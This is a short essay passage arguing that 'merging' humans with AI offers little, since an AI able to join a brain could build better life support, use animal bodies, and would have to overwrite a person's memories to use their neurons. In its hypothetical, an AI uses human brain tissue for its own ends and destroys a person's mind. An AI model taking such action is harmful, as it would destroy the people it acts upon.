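A defender of merging might reply that an adult brain has advantages over a mere collection of neurons. It has spent decades organising itself, and its body can keep it alive for eighty years, whereas the best machine keeps neurons alive for six months. These advantages are real today, but an AI able to join itself to a human brain could presumably also build a better life-support system. If it needed a living body, it could use an animal's, since researchers already transplant human organoids into rodents. A human body also uses about 100 watts, five times as much as its brain alone, which removes much of the energy saving that made tissue attractive.

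An adult brain's organisation is also of limited use to anyone else, because its connections hold one person's memories, habits and wishes. The brain has no idle region for an AI to use, since the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains is false. An AI could learn what a person knew by asking them. To use only the cells, it would have to overwrite what they held, which would destroy the person's mind instead of merging with it.
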